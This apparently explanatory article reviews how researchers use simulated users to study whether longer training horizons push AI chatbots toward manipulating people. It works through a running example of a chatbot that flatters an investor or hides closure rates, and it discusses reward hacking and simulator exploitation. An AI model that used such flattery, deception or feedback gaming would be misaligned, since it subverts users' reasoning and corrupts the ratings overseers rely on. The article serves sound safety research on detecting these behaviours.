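# Simulated users as a test of whether longer optimization horizons lead AI agents to manipulate people

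## What simulated users are and why they are used to study manipulation

A simulated user is a program, usually a language model, that plays the person in a conversation with an AI system. The agent is the AI system that researchers are training or testing. Simulated users produce practice conversations in bulk, and they predate today's chatbots. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) cites work from 2002 on dialogue systems that learn by trial and error from talking to simulated users. Early simulated users followed rules. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes how a programmer gave the simulated user a goal and an agenda of pending actions, and the agenda determined what it did next. Language models have since replaced these rules, so a simulated user can now talk about almost anything.

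AI safety researchers also use simulated users to study whether an agent rewarded for pleasing people might learn to manipulate them. They worry more when the training counts rewards from many turns ahead. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of a recommender system that cannot make a user addicted in one step but could do so over many. Testing this on real people is expensive and sometimes unethical, so researchers write simulated users with human-like weaknesses and train agents on them. It is then hard to tell how much of a result comes from the agent's incentives and how much from the way the researchers wrote the user.

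The running example is a chatbot that gives advice on personal decisions. A user with some savings asks it whether to invest in a restaurant that a friend is opening. After each reply, the user can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer trains the chatbot to get thumbs-up.

### Reinforcement learning on conversations

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. In a conversation, each turn consists of a user's message and the agent's reply, which is the agent's action. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply, given the conversation so far. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model. The reward is a number given to a reply or to a whole conversation, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down.

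Training goes in rounds. In each round, the agent holds a batch of conversations, each conversation receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make replies like the higher-reward ones more likely. The developer specifies what is rewarded but never has to define good advice, so the agent learns whatever habits earned a thumbs-up.

The optimization horizon is the number of future turns whose rewards count toward training a given reply. It can differ from the length of the conversation. For example, a developer can run ten-turn conversations and still train each reply only on the rating that immediately follows it.

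Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, write the probability of a whole conversation $\mathcal{T}$ of $N$ turns as a product:

$$P(\mathcal{T}) = \prod_{t=0}^{N-1} P_U(u_{t+1}\mid c_t)\; P_A(a_{t+1}\mid c_t, u_{t+1})$$

Here $c_t$ is everything said up to turn $t$, $u$ is a user message, $a$ is an agent reply, $P_U$ describes the user and $P_A$ is the agent's policy. Training the agent changes only $P_A$. But the user's next message depends on $c$, which includes the agent's replies, so the agent can still influence what the user writes.

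In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) make the same point in reinforcement learning terms. They describe the user as the environment's transition function, which determines what situation follows from an action. A chatbot's environment is a person, just as a chess program's environment is a board and an opponent. If changing the person reliably increases reward, the chatbot can learn to do so during training.

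In this loop, a simulated user can both write the next message and supply the feedback that becomes the reward. Most current simulators only write messages, according to Naous and colleagues, and researchers use separate judge models for scoring. Suh and colleagues use two judge models, which read the finished conversation and a description, hidden from the agent, of what the user wanted. Each judge gives a score from 0 to 10.

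Who does the scoring matters a good deal in a study of manipulation. An outside judge reading the restaurant conversation may mark down a reply that flatters the user into a bad investment, while the flattered user would have given it a thumbs-up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore simulated the user's own rating, separately from any follow-up message, when they trained agents on ratings from vulnerable simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In two of their four settings there is no follow-up message, and the simulated user consists of an opening text and a rating. They call feedback gameable when an agent can turn it positive by harmful means, such as flattery or a lie the user cannot check.

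Real people's messages can also differ from their ratings. Naous and colleagues point out that someone who notices that an answer is incomplete will often just rephrase the request without expressing disappointment. They had a language model label about 239,000 user turns from real ChatGPT conversations, and it classed 85% as neutral, 14% as criticism and a little over 1% as praise. A simulator that copies how people write could therefore still be poor at predicting what they would reward. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry that a simulated user who judges an agent's work may sound perfectly natural while approving something that is broken.

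### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. All three have counterexamples. Nagging and guilt trips are hard to describe as hidden influence, since the target usually knows what is happening. Misdirection can work without any pressure. A broader definition that covers every influence except rational argument would also count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation.

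To measure manipulation, researchers use a working distinction between it and rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which the person remains free to weigh and reject. It defines manipulation as influence that circumvents or degrades the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Coercion instead restricts the person's options, and deception is a form of manipulation that works by deliberately causing false beliefs.

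In the restaurant case, a chatbot is persuading if it reports how often new restaurants close and asks how much the user can afford to lose, even if the user's mind changes completely. It is manipulating if it leaves out the closure rate, praises the user's instincts and hints that doubtful relatives are envious, even if the restaurant thrives. Akbulut and colleagues would say that the manipulative conversation contains process harm, the harm of subverting someone's reasoning, whatever the outcome. Outcome harm also requires that the influence works and that the change is bad for the person.

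It is hard to decide whether manipulation by a language model also requires intent. Carroll and colleagues list intent as one of four axes along which notions of AI manipulation vary, together with incentives, covertness and harm, and they note that there is no consensus on how to measure it. The definition in *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) does not require intent. Under that definition, an agent's communication is manipulative if the human responds in a way that benefits the agent, and does so because of bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state, or a penalty the agent imposes for not complying. "Benefits the agent" is clear here because the designer wrote the reward function and can check whether the response raised the reward. Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition is broad enough to include shocking pictures of what smoking does,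 and perhaps some jokes.

This version is still the most usable for training experiments, because it ties manipulation to reward and doesn't require any claims about the agent's inner life. It is harder to apply when the target is a simulated user, because it is doubtful that a program's "reasoning" can be bypassed in the relevant sense. Researchers therefore have to judge whether the agent's messages are manipulative by what they would do to a person.

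### Belief, preference and rating

The conversation can affect the restaurant investor in several ways. A belief shift is a change in what the user says is true, such as the restaurant's chances of surviving, between the start and end of the conversation. A preference shift is a lasting change in what the user wants or values, as when a user who cared about security now cares more about taking part in something exciting. The user may also press thumbs-up just because they enjoyed the conversation, without any change in beliefs or values.

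Belief and preference are easy to confuse because a changed belief usually changes what people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may stop preferring the toothpaste, but she still wants healthy teeth. Some economists have argued that changes in information can explain even addiction and the effects of marketing, with no change in underlying preferences. According to the entry, it is doubtful that such models can cover every case.

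To distinguish a changed belief from a changed preference, a researcher can correct the belief and check whether the user still wants to invest. If the user no longer wants to invest after hearing the true closure rate, the agent had changed a belief. If a user who was previously cautious with money accepts the true rate and still wants to invest, a changed preference is the better explanation.

Many experiments on manipulation measure only the user's rating, because training uses it. A rise in thumbs-up ratings could mean that the agent deeply changed the user, that it complimented a user who likes compliments but was otherwise unchanged, or that it gave better advice. Ratings can also miss real influence, because a user may adopt a false belief without rating the reply any higher.

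Measured beliefs are better compared with a no-influence baseline, which is how the user's beliefs or preferences would have developed without the agent's action. People change their minds without a chatbot too, and Carroll and colleagues warn against using the person's starting point as the standard because that would count all learning as damage. For a real investor, the no-influence baseline is a counterfactual that researchers can estimate only by comparing groups. A simulated investor can go through the same week twice from the same starting state, once with the chatbot and once without.

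### Why researchers seldom train on people

One reason to simulate users is that recruiting real ones for every evaluation is expensive, and Zhou and colleagues add that it makes comparisons hard to repeat. Training multiplies the expense because each update to the agent requires new conversations. The old ones show only how people responded to the previous version. If the updated chatbot now opens with a compliment, for example, nobody has yet reacted to that compliment. Williams and colleagues prepared about 128,000 different conversation openings for their simulations.

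To keep getting feedback for training, a developer can release each version to the public and retrain on the responses, or it can use simulated users. Williams and colleagues document that companies with a product already do the first. Outside researchers mostly depend on those companies for access. Carroll and colleagues observe that owners of recommender systems rarely permit studies that might embarrass them.

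Using real people also raises an ethical problem, which is worse for training than for testing. Akbulut and colleagues, who tested a finished model on human participants, hold that inducing real harm in an experiment is not defensible, so they chose low-stakes tasks and debriefed everyone afterwards. Training the restaurant chatbot on real people would have to go much further. The chatbot would learn to flatter only if users rewarded flattery, and each update would expose the next batch of participants to a more practised flatterer. A positive result would therefore require harming people repeatedly, with a chatbot that became better at it. Simulated users allow the same kind of training without harming participants.

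### What a simulation can support

Kenton and colleagues warned in 2021 that simulated humans would have quirks real humans lack, and that the behaviour of an agent trained on them might not carry over to people. An agent can even learn to exploit these quirks, which is called simulator exploitation. If the simulated investor gives a thumbs-up to any reply containing the word "congratulations", training will produce a chatbot that congratulates everybody, and researchers will learn nothing about people from it. How much such flaws matter depends on which of three claims the researcher wants to make.

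A *possibility claim* is that a behaviour can arise at all, for example that training on thumbs-up ratings can turn a decent advice chatbot into one that talks users into bad investments. This kind of claim requires the least from the simulator, which only has to respond as some people would, even if they are few. Williams and colleagues defend their simulated ratings on this ground. They expect such people to exist because some users like validation, some judge advice before its consequences arrive, many cannot see everything a chatbot did, and a few may deliberately reward harmful replies.

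A researcher who writes a simulated user that rewards flattery, however, has already decided that flattery works. The experiment can still test whether a model that its developers trained to behave well learns to flatter during further training, and what form the flattery takes. The results are useful evidence about learning algorithms, but they don't show how many real users reward flattery.

A *comparison claim* is that the behaviour arises more under one training setup than another, for example with a long horizon rather than a short one. Such a claim can be correct even if the simulator is wrong about a lot. If simulated investors are twice as easy to flatter as real ones, and the error inflates both results alike, the simulation may still rank the two setups correctly. Zhou and colleagues use a similar standard when they check whether simulated conversations rank agents in the same order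 as a reference ranking.

The simulator must accurately model whatever differs between the setups, which for horizons is how influence builds up over turns. Suppose the long-horizon chatbot agrees with everything the user says for four turns, then recommends the investment in the fifth. This strategy works if simulated users grow more trusting with each agreeable reply. Real users might instead grow suspicious, which could reverse the result of the comparison. A simulated user with no memory of earlier turns would hide any difference caused by this buildup of influence.

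A *size claim* is about how large the effect would be among real users, such as how many would invest who otherwise would not, and how much they would lose. It requires a simulator with realistic numbers for susceptibility, which is how readily a user's state or feedback changes under a given kind of influence. Susceptibility must vary across simulated users as it does across the chatbot's real users. It must also go with the right cues in what users write, because an agent that can recognise easily flattered users will treat them differently. People also ask someone else for a second opinion or leave for good, so a simulation in which users always stay for the next turn will overstate what an agent can achieve by manipulating them over many turns. Researchers have to measure all of these quantities in people rather than rely on a language model's impression of a typical user, and the resulting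 estimate can be no better than those measurements.

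## What the horizon is predicted to change

The usual prediction is that an agent will manipulate people more if its training counts rewards from further in the future. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) says that recommender systems trained over long horizons will have direct incentives to manipulate users, for example by shifting their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. But other researchers had found exceptions, in which influence increases reward within a single step or stops increasing it as the horizon grows. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that covers all of these cases and makes the prediction precise enough to test.

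### A model of a user who can change

Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function. The model of Carroll and colleagues has a family of reward functions instead, one for each state the person might be in. They call it a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, and write it as

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

For a chatbot, $\mathcal{S}$ contains the possible conversation histories and $\mathcal{A}$ the possible replies. $\Theta$ contains the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates a reply, such as preferences, beliefs and mood, and $R_\theta$ is the reward the person gives in that state. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next conversation history and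 cognitive state, so a reply can change the person as well as the conversation.

In the restaurant example, a cautious user gives the reply "go for it" a thumbs-down, and an excited user gives it a thumbs-up. The chatbot's current reply affects whether the user will be cautious or excited when rating the next one.

A developer who trains on ratings given after every turn is maximizing the real-time reward over a horizon of $H$ turns:

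$$U_{\text{RT}} = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1}, \qquad r_t = R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the person's rating for turn $t$, given from the state they are in at that turn. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI system that can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob initially hates them and rates the exposure −100, but he rates the system 10 when it does nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further conspiracy theory +100. Over two steps, his ratings total 0 if the system exposes him and 20 if it does nothing. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so a system that maximizes the total should convert him.

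This result depends on when Bob gives his rating. If he instead gives a single rating at the end, converting him is optimal even with a horizon of one, because by then he is already a conspiracy theorist. An experiment that compares ratings after every turn with one rating at the end therefore changes both the horizon and which version of the user gives the rating.

### Influence relative to inaction

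To define the no-influence baseline, Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always takes an action that amounts to doing nothing. The person's cognitive states over time form a path $\xi^\theta$, and the inaction policy gives each possible path some probability. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it gives the paths different probabilities:

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

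An influence incentive exists if every optimal policy influences the person in this sense. If an agent could get just as much reward without influencing the person, there is no incentive, even though some optimal policies may still influence them.

The definition also includes side effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to change the person, this objective creates an influence incentive, even though changing the person does not help the agent get reward. Some earlier definitions would exclude this case because they require that the agent would benefit from controlling the person's state.

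An influence incentive is not always an incentive to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad she was nudged and wants more nudges. Her case has the same rewards and transitions as Bob's, so the mathematics does not distinguish them, yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories. Researchers therefore have to judge the agent's methods separately.

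The definition is also very broad for a chatbot. If beliefs are part of $\theta$, almost any useful answer is influence, since even telling the restaurant investor the true closure rate changes a belief. Carroll and colleagues think that a change in belief alone should generally not count as a change in someone's reward function, but they add that current methods for learning rewards from feedback can't reliably separate the two. Testing one specified kind of influence at a time is therefore more useful, such as hiding the closure rate to make a cautious user excited. The hypothesis is that agents trained with a longer horizon will do this more often, given the same simulated user, ratings and conversation length.

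### Three effects of a longer horizon

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Carroll and colleagues point out that an agent cannot carry out a strategy of $N$ steps during training if its horizon is shorter than $N$. Teaching someone a difficult concept takes several turns, and so does winning their trust before giving them bad advice.

This argument assumes that the conversation ends when the horizon does, which is how Carroll and colleagues mostly use the term "horizon". In a ten-turn conversation where only the next rating counts, the restaurant chatbot can still carry out a five-turn strategy, but training gives the early steps no credit for the later payoff. Because conversation length limits what the agent can do and the horizon limits what training reinforces, an experiment that lengthens both cannot show which one mattered.

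A longer horizon also gives an agent more time to benefit from influencing a user. An agent that spends several turns on influence may get worse ratings in those turns than one that just helps. Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues gives a condition under which the later gains eventually outweigh this loss. It applies to a finite DR-MDP in which the person has two cognitive states, $\theta_0$ before influence and $\theta_\Delta$ after it. Transitions are deterministic, a particular influence action is needed to change the person, and the change is permanent. The theorem compares long-run average rewards. The average $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ is the limit of $(r_0 + \dots + r_{h-1})/h$ as the number of turns $h$ grows, when policy $\pi$ starts from conversation $s$ with the person in state $\theta$.

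Let $s'_\Delta$ be the situation just after the influence action, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never influence the person. If some policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\bar r(\pi, s'_\Delta, \theta_\Delta) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon$$

for some positive $\epsilon$, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. In words, if the agent can earn more per turn from the changed person than it could ever earn per turn from the unchanged one, a sufficiently long horizon makes influence optimal.

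The proof constructs an agent that reaches the point of influence as quickly as possible, influences the person and then follows $\pi$. The agent loses a fixed amount of reward by influencing the person, but its advantage afterwards grows by more than $\epsilon$ per turn on average, so the advantage eventually exceeds the loss, however large the loss is.

The theorem doesn't give the length of that horizon, which could be a few turns or millions. It also assumes that the person never changes back or leaves, and real users do both. Finally, it describes optimal policies, which training may fail to find. An agent that never tries the influence action will not learn that it leads to more reward, so a negative result in training doesn't show that the incentive was absent.

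Finally, a longer horizon can remove an agent's incentive to influence users when that influence lowers later rewards. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait. A trusting user gives clickbait a higher immediate reward, but then becomes disillusioned and gives lower rewards afterwards. An agent with a horizon of one step therefore maximizes reward by showing a trusting user clickbait, while an agent that always looks at least two steps ahead shows the news instead.

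This example has some basis in practice. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its test succeeded. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models a similar problem in which dissatisfied users may leave. In that model too, the content with the highest immediate reward is not necessarily the best for keeping users.

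Carroll and colleagues point out that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for the recommender to learn to make users addicted. They had warned in 2023 that such long-horizon manipulation would probably be harder to detect and measure. A fall in clickbait is therefore weak evidence that manipulation has fallen overall.

All three effects can also apply to the same kind of influence. In one example from the 2024 paper, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per turn. Influence gives −10 in each of the first two turns, then 9 in the third and one less each turn after that. The agent's first choice commits it to one course or the other. With a horizon of one, it cannot change the person. With horizons of two to five, it can, but doing so yields less total reward than doing nothing. Influence is optimal at horizons of six to fifteen, but not at sixteen or more. Researchers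 who compared only horizons of 3 and 20 would conclude that the horizon made no difference, because influence is not optimal at either.

### When influence breaks even

A simpler example shows how to calculate the turning point. Suppose that ordinary help earns the restaurant chatbot a reward of 1 per turn, and that an influence attempt always succeeds. The attempt earns 0 in the first turn, because the cautious user dislikes the pressure, and 1.5 in every later turn, because the user is now excited.

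| Turns counted | Ordinary help | Influence attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.5 |

Over $H$ turns, help earns $H$ and influence earns $1.5(H-1)$. They tie at three turns, so there is no incentive to influence, and influence earns more from four turns on. The condition in Theorem 1 holds because influence averages 1.5 per turn in the long run and help averages 1. More generally, if an attempt at influence loses $c$ relative to help in its first turn and gains $g$ in each later turn, it earns more overall when $H > 1 + c/g$. An attempt that can fail needs more turns to break even.

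An agent has little to gain from influencing a simulated user who is nearly always satisfied with honest help. If a thumbs-up is worth 1 and honest help gets one 90% of the time, an attempt at influence that gets nothing in the first turn can gain at most 0.1 in each later turn. It therefore raises the total rating only if the conversation lasts more than ten turns.

Many training algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each turn it is delayed, rather than using a sharp cutoff. In a conversation with no fixed end, help is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and influence $1.5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so influence is worth more when $\gamma$ is above two thirds. Researchers can therefore vary the horizon by changing $\gamma$ while keeping the conversations the same length.

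A delayed drop in ratings complicates the calculation. Suppose the excited user gives 1.5 for six turns, then realises what the investment will cost and gives 0 from then on. An attempt in the first turn now earns 9 in total, however long the conversation lasts. In a conversation that ends after ten turns, that is less than the 10 from ordinary help, but the chatbot can do better than either by waiting. It helps for three turns, makes the attempt in the fourth and collects six good ratings, for a total of 12, because the conversation ends before the user's regret can affect the ratings.

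In an endless conversation, a chatbot that always looks ten turns ahead never starts to influence the user, because at every turn its best plan is to help now and start the influence later. Carroll and colleagues also distinguish the length of an episode from the depth of planning. In their clickbait example, a recommender whose episode is about to end shows clickbait in the last step because it has no later reward to lose. A testbed with short, fixed conversations can therefore produce influence near the end that would be less likely in an ongoing relationship. Researchers should also measure the user's state after the final rating, since some of the damage may appear only then.

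### What it means for a chatbot to do nothing

All of these definitions depend on an inaction policy, and it isn't obvious what that is for a chatbot. Silence is one candidate, but a user who asks for advice and gets no reply may take the silence as disapproval or ask the friend who is opening the restaurant. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. A world where the chatbot was never deployed therefore differs from one where it is deployed but does nothing.

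The starting point of the comparison matters too. *Low impact agency* (2023) distinguishes a baseline in which the agent has never acted from one in which it stops acting now. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a highway, where suddenly doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Similarly, a chatbot that has described only the restaurant's advantages does not become neutral by falling silent. Comparing each turn with silence from that turn on would also miss the influence of the earlier turns.

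Researchers can instead choose an active default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal whose reference is an agent that always delegates to a human. For the investor, this could be a financial adviser, though an adviser would influence them too. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) likens the default to the baseline in a study of treatment effects. The researcher has to choose that baseline, and it can be something other than no treatment. Carroll and colleagues make such a choice in the clickbait example, where ordinary news counts as inaction. They expect a recommender based on upvotes to show ordinary news by default, and they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

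The choice of comparison group can change the result. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the comparison group used flip cards instead of talking to a model. On health topics, people who talked to a model that had not been told to manipulate them were less likely to strengthen their existing belief than people who used the cards. The result might have been different if the comparison group had received no information.

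The choice of baseline can reverse a comparison of horizons. Suppose that an investor who talks to nobody gives the restaurant a 40% chance of surviving, and one who reads a card with the closure rate gives it 30%. After talking to a short-horizon chatbot, the investor says 30%, and after talking to a long-horizon chatbot, 42%. Compared with no conversation, the short-horizon chatbot shifted the belief by 10 percentage points and the long-horizon one by only 2. Compared with the card, the short-horizon chatbot didn't shift the belief at all, and the long-horizon one shifted it by 12 points.

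In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object to inaction as a standard on more general grounds. They argue that any system which structures an interaction makes some choices easier than others, so no design is neutral. They also criticise a rule proposed by Carroll and colleagues, under which an AI policy must be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could have. Inaction always passes this test, so Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend doing nothing in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is conservative in this way.

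This is a serious problem for deciding how an agent should behave, but less so for measuring what it did. Carroll and colleagues defend the inaction policy as a tool for theoretical analysis, and advise more caution about influence where it is especially hard to define. With simulated users, researchers can run the same user through several baselines, such as no conversation, a neutral information card and the chatbot before training. If the long-horizon agent causes more influence of the specified kind under all of them, the result does not depend on a debatable choice of baseline. If the ranking changes between baselines, researchers should report which baseline produced which result.

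### Horizons that are longer than they appear

Experimenters also need to check that a short horizon really is short. Carroll and colleagues discuss a recommender that picks one video at a time but scores each by the predicted length of the user's whole session. The company deploys the recommender, collects new data, retrains the prediction model and repeats. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this procedure converges on the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. In practice, accurate predictions are hard to make and users' behaviour keeps changing, so it is unclear how closely real recommenders match this result.

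If a developer trains each chatbot reply separately but scores it by whether the user returns next week, the effective horizon is at least a week. A simulated rating could also lengthen the horizon if the language model producing it is prompted to account for how the user will feel later. For a horizon of one reply, the rating must cover only that reply.

Shortening the horizon to a single reply doesn't remove all influence on the user. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a language model may still infer something about the user's state and tailor that reply to win approval. Exploiting the scoring doesn't require a long horizon either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found some of the same exploits, such as stacking up questions, in both single-turn training and multi-turn training with simulated users.

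### What a testbed should check

The prediction is clearest for influence that lowers reward at first and raises it later. If researchers know the ratings their simulated user gives, they can calculate the break-even point before training and test horizons on both sides of it. In the restaurant example, the chatbot should learn to influence the user when its horizon is four turns but not when it is two. Researchers can then lower the reward the excited user gives from 1.5 to 1.1, which moves the break-even point from three turns to eleven. If the behaviour still appears at the same horizon as before, the incentive in the model probably didn't cause it.

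Influence that takes several turns should be impossible in shorter conversations. In longer ones, an agent trained only on immediate ratings should use it less often than one also trained on later ratings, unless each step earns a good rating. Immediate flattery should appear at every horizon if it earns a good rating and doesn't lower later ratings. Flattery in a long-horizon agent is therefore not evidence that the horizon caused it, so researchers also need to compare that agent with one trained only on immediate ratings.

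When influence earns a high rating now but loses the user's trust later, the prediction reverses. Short-horizon agents should use it more than long-horizon agents, which should give it up except perhaps near the end of a fixed-length conversation. This effect can appear in a testbed only if the simulated user remembers being misled and then lowers later ratings or leaves. Researchers should therefore test several horizons and count each kind of influence separately, since the total could stay the same while an agent switches from using clickbait to slowly making users dependent on itself.

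## Building a simulated user, and how its design decides which influence works

The break-even points in the restaurant example depend on how much a cautious user dislikes pressure, how generously an excited user rates the chatbot, and how often pressure makes a cautious user excited. Researchers would have to measure these quantities in real users, but the designer of a simulated user sets them, often without writing down a number. For example, one line in a prompt asking a language model to play a sceptical investor can determine how often flattery works.

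Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, split a simulated user into parts that make these decisions easier to see. The user starts in a state $z_0$, such as a mood or an intention, and has a fixed profile $k$ that governs how the state reacts to the agent. At each turn, one rule updates the state and another produces the user's next message:

$$z_t \sim P_{\text{dyn}}(z_t \mid h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, k), \qquad u_t \sim P_{\text{resp}}(u_t \mid h_{t-1}, z_t)$$

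Here $h_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, including the agent's latest reply, and $u_t$ is the user's message. A study of manipulation also needs a rule that turns the user's state into feedback. The designer must therefore decide what state the user carries between turns, how messages change it, how the user replies, and how the user gives feedback.

There are three main types of simulator. A role-playing simulator is a general language model prompted to act as a user. A fine-tuned simulator is a language model trained on real users' messages. A structured simulator stores the user's beliefs or preferences explicitly and updates them by a stated rule.

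| Choice | Role-playing | Fine-tuned | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and transcript | Transcript, sometimes with hidden thoughts | Stored values, such as probabilities |
| Change | The model's own reaction to the transcript | Patterns learned from logs | An equation |
| Reply | On task but polished | Natural but inclined to drift | A language model puts the state into words |
| Feedback | A rating or belief, on request | None, unless trained to give it | Read from the stored state |

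### What the user carries between turns

A role-playing simulator usually has no memory apart from its prompt and the transcript. According to Suh and colleagues, the most common version has a prompt that gives the model a goal and some advice, such as to avoid being too detailed. They also describe a version that starts from a real user's opening message and one that adds a persona. In all three, the model rereads the conversation at every turn. Any trust the restaurant investor has in the chatbot exists only in how the model interprets the earlier messages.

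A longer prompt doesn't change this. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user a hidden profile with one of four kinds of resistance, a set of motives and a starting level of trust. They wanted users to become permanently resistant to any strategy that the persuader repeated more than twice without progress. But their program doesn't count repetitions or track trust, so this happens only if the language model detects the repetition. They took the kinds of resistance from psychological research, but describe specific rules, such as the repetition limit, as their own design choices.

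A fine-tuned simulator learns from conversation logs how real users talk, but it is hard to steer towards a particular kind of user. A common method is to have a language model read each finished conversation and label the user, for example as "easily frustrated". The simulator then learns to write messages that fit the label. Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that the user may have become frustrated only because the old agent was unhelpful. A simulator given that label will sound frustrated even when a new agent answers perfectly.

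In one worked example, an agent recommends one of two items. Users buy the first item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20%. The old agent recommended both equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A new agent that always recommends the first item would sell to 80% of real users. But if the simulator uses the purchase rate in the logs to decide in advance who will buy, the new agent still appears to sell to only 50%. Similarly, a simulated investor labeled "ends up investing" would invest whatever the chatbot said, so researchers could not use it to learn whether manipulation leads more people to invest.

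Tennenholtz and colleagues also prove that this error compounds. They measure it by the ratio between the true and simulated probabilities of the user's messages. If each turn contributes a variance of at least $\eta$, the variance over $T$ turns is at least $(1+\eta)^T - 1$. With $\eta = 0.1$, this lower bound is 0.33 for three turns and 5.7 for twenty. Such a simulator is therefore least reliable in long conversations, which matter most for long horizons. The researchers recommend fixing in advance only the user's traits and ways of reacting, such as low patience, and letting frustration grow or fade in response to the agent.

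Designers can also train a simulator to produce a hidden state at each turn. *MIMESIS* (2026) used real users' reports of why they sent their messages to train a simulator that reasons privately before it writes.

In a structured simulator, researchers can read the simulated user's state directly and check whether a better rating came with a changed belief. But the simulated user can change only in ways the designer included. For example, if the simulator stores the user's beliefs about a restaurant but not their trust in the chatbot, the chatbot can't become more persuasive in the fifth turn by building trust in the first four.

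### How messages change the user

The update rule determines how many turns an influence strategy needs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules from psychology and economics. The standard is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a claim by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A generalization by the economist David Grether adds two exponents. For a claim that is either true or false, it is

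$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta}$$

When both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. A user with $\beta$ above 1 overreacts to evidence, and one with $\beta$ below 1 underreacts. A user with $\alpha$ below 1 gives too little weight to their prior belief. Another rule, affine distortion, averages the Bayesian result with a fixed reference belief, such as the user's starting belief.

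Suppose the investor gives the restaurant a 40% chance of surviving and will invest once that reaches 80%. Each turn, the chatbot offers a new, independent point in the restaurant's favour, which the investor considers twice as likely to be true of a restaurant that will survive as of one that will fail.

| Update rule | Belief after one message | Messages needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Overreaction ($\beta = 2$) | 73% | 2 |
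| Bayes' rule | 57% | 3 |
| Underreaction ($\beta = 0.5$) | 49% | 6 |
| Halfway between Bayes' rule and the starting belief | 49% | Never |

The last two users look identical after one message. But one invests after six messages, while the other can never go above 70%, because half the weight stays on the original 40%. So a designer who checks only a simulated user's response to a single message can be badly wrong about the effect of a long conversation.

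Cheng and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such rules when a prompt describes them. They used records of trials held from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A program revealed the evidence over three rounds, and a language model played the court. When the evidence most favourable to conviction came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted after one round in 55.5% of cases under Bayes' rule, 6.8% under affine distortion and 88.0% with overreaction. The conviction rate also depended on the model, with GPT-OSS-120B convicting in 93.5% of cases under the same Bayesian instructions and order of evidence.

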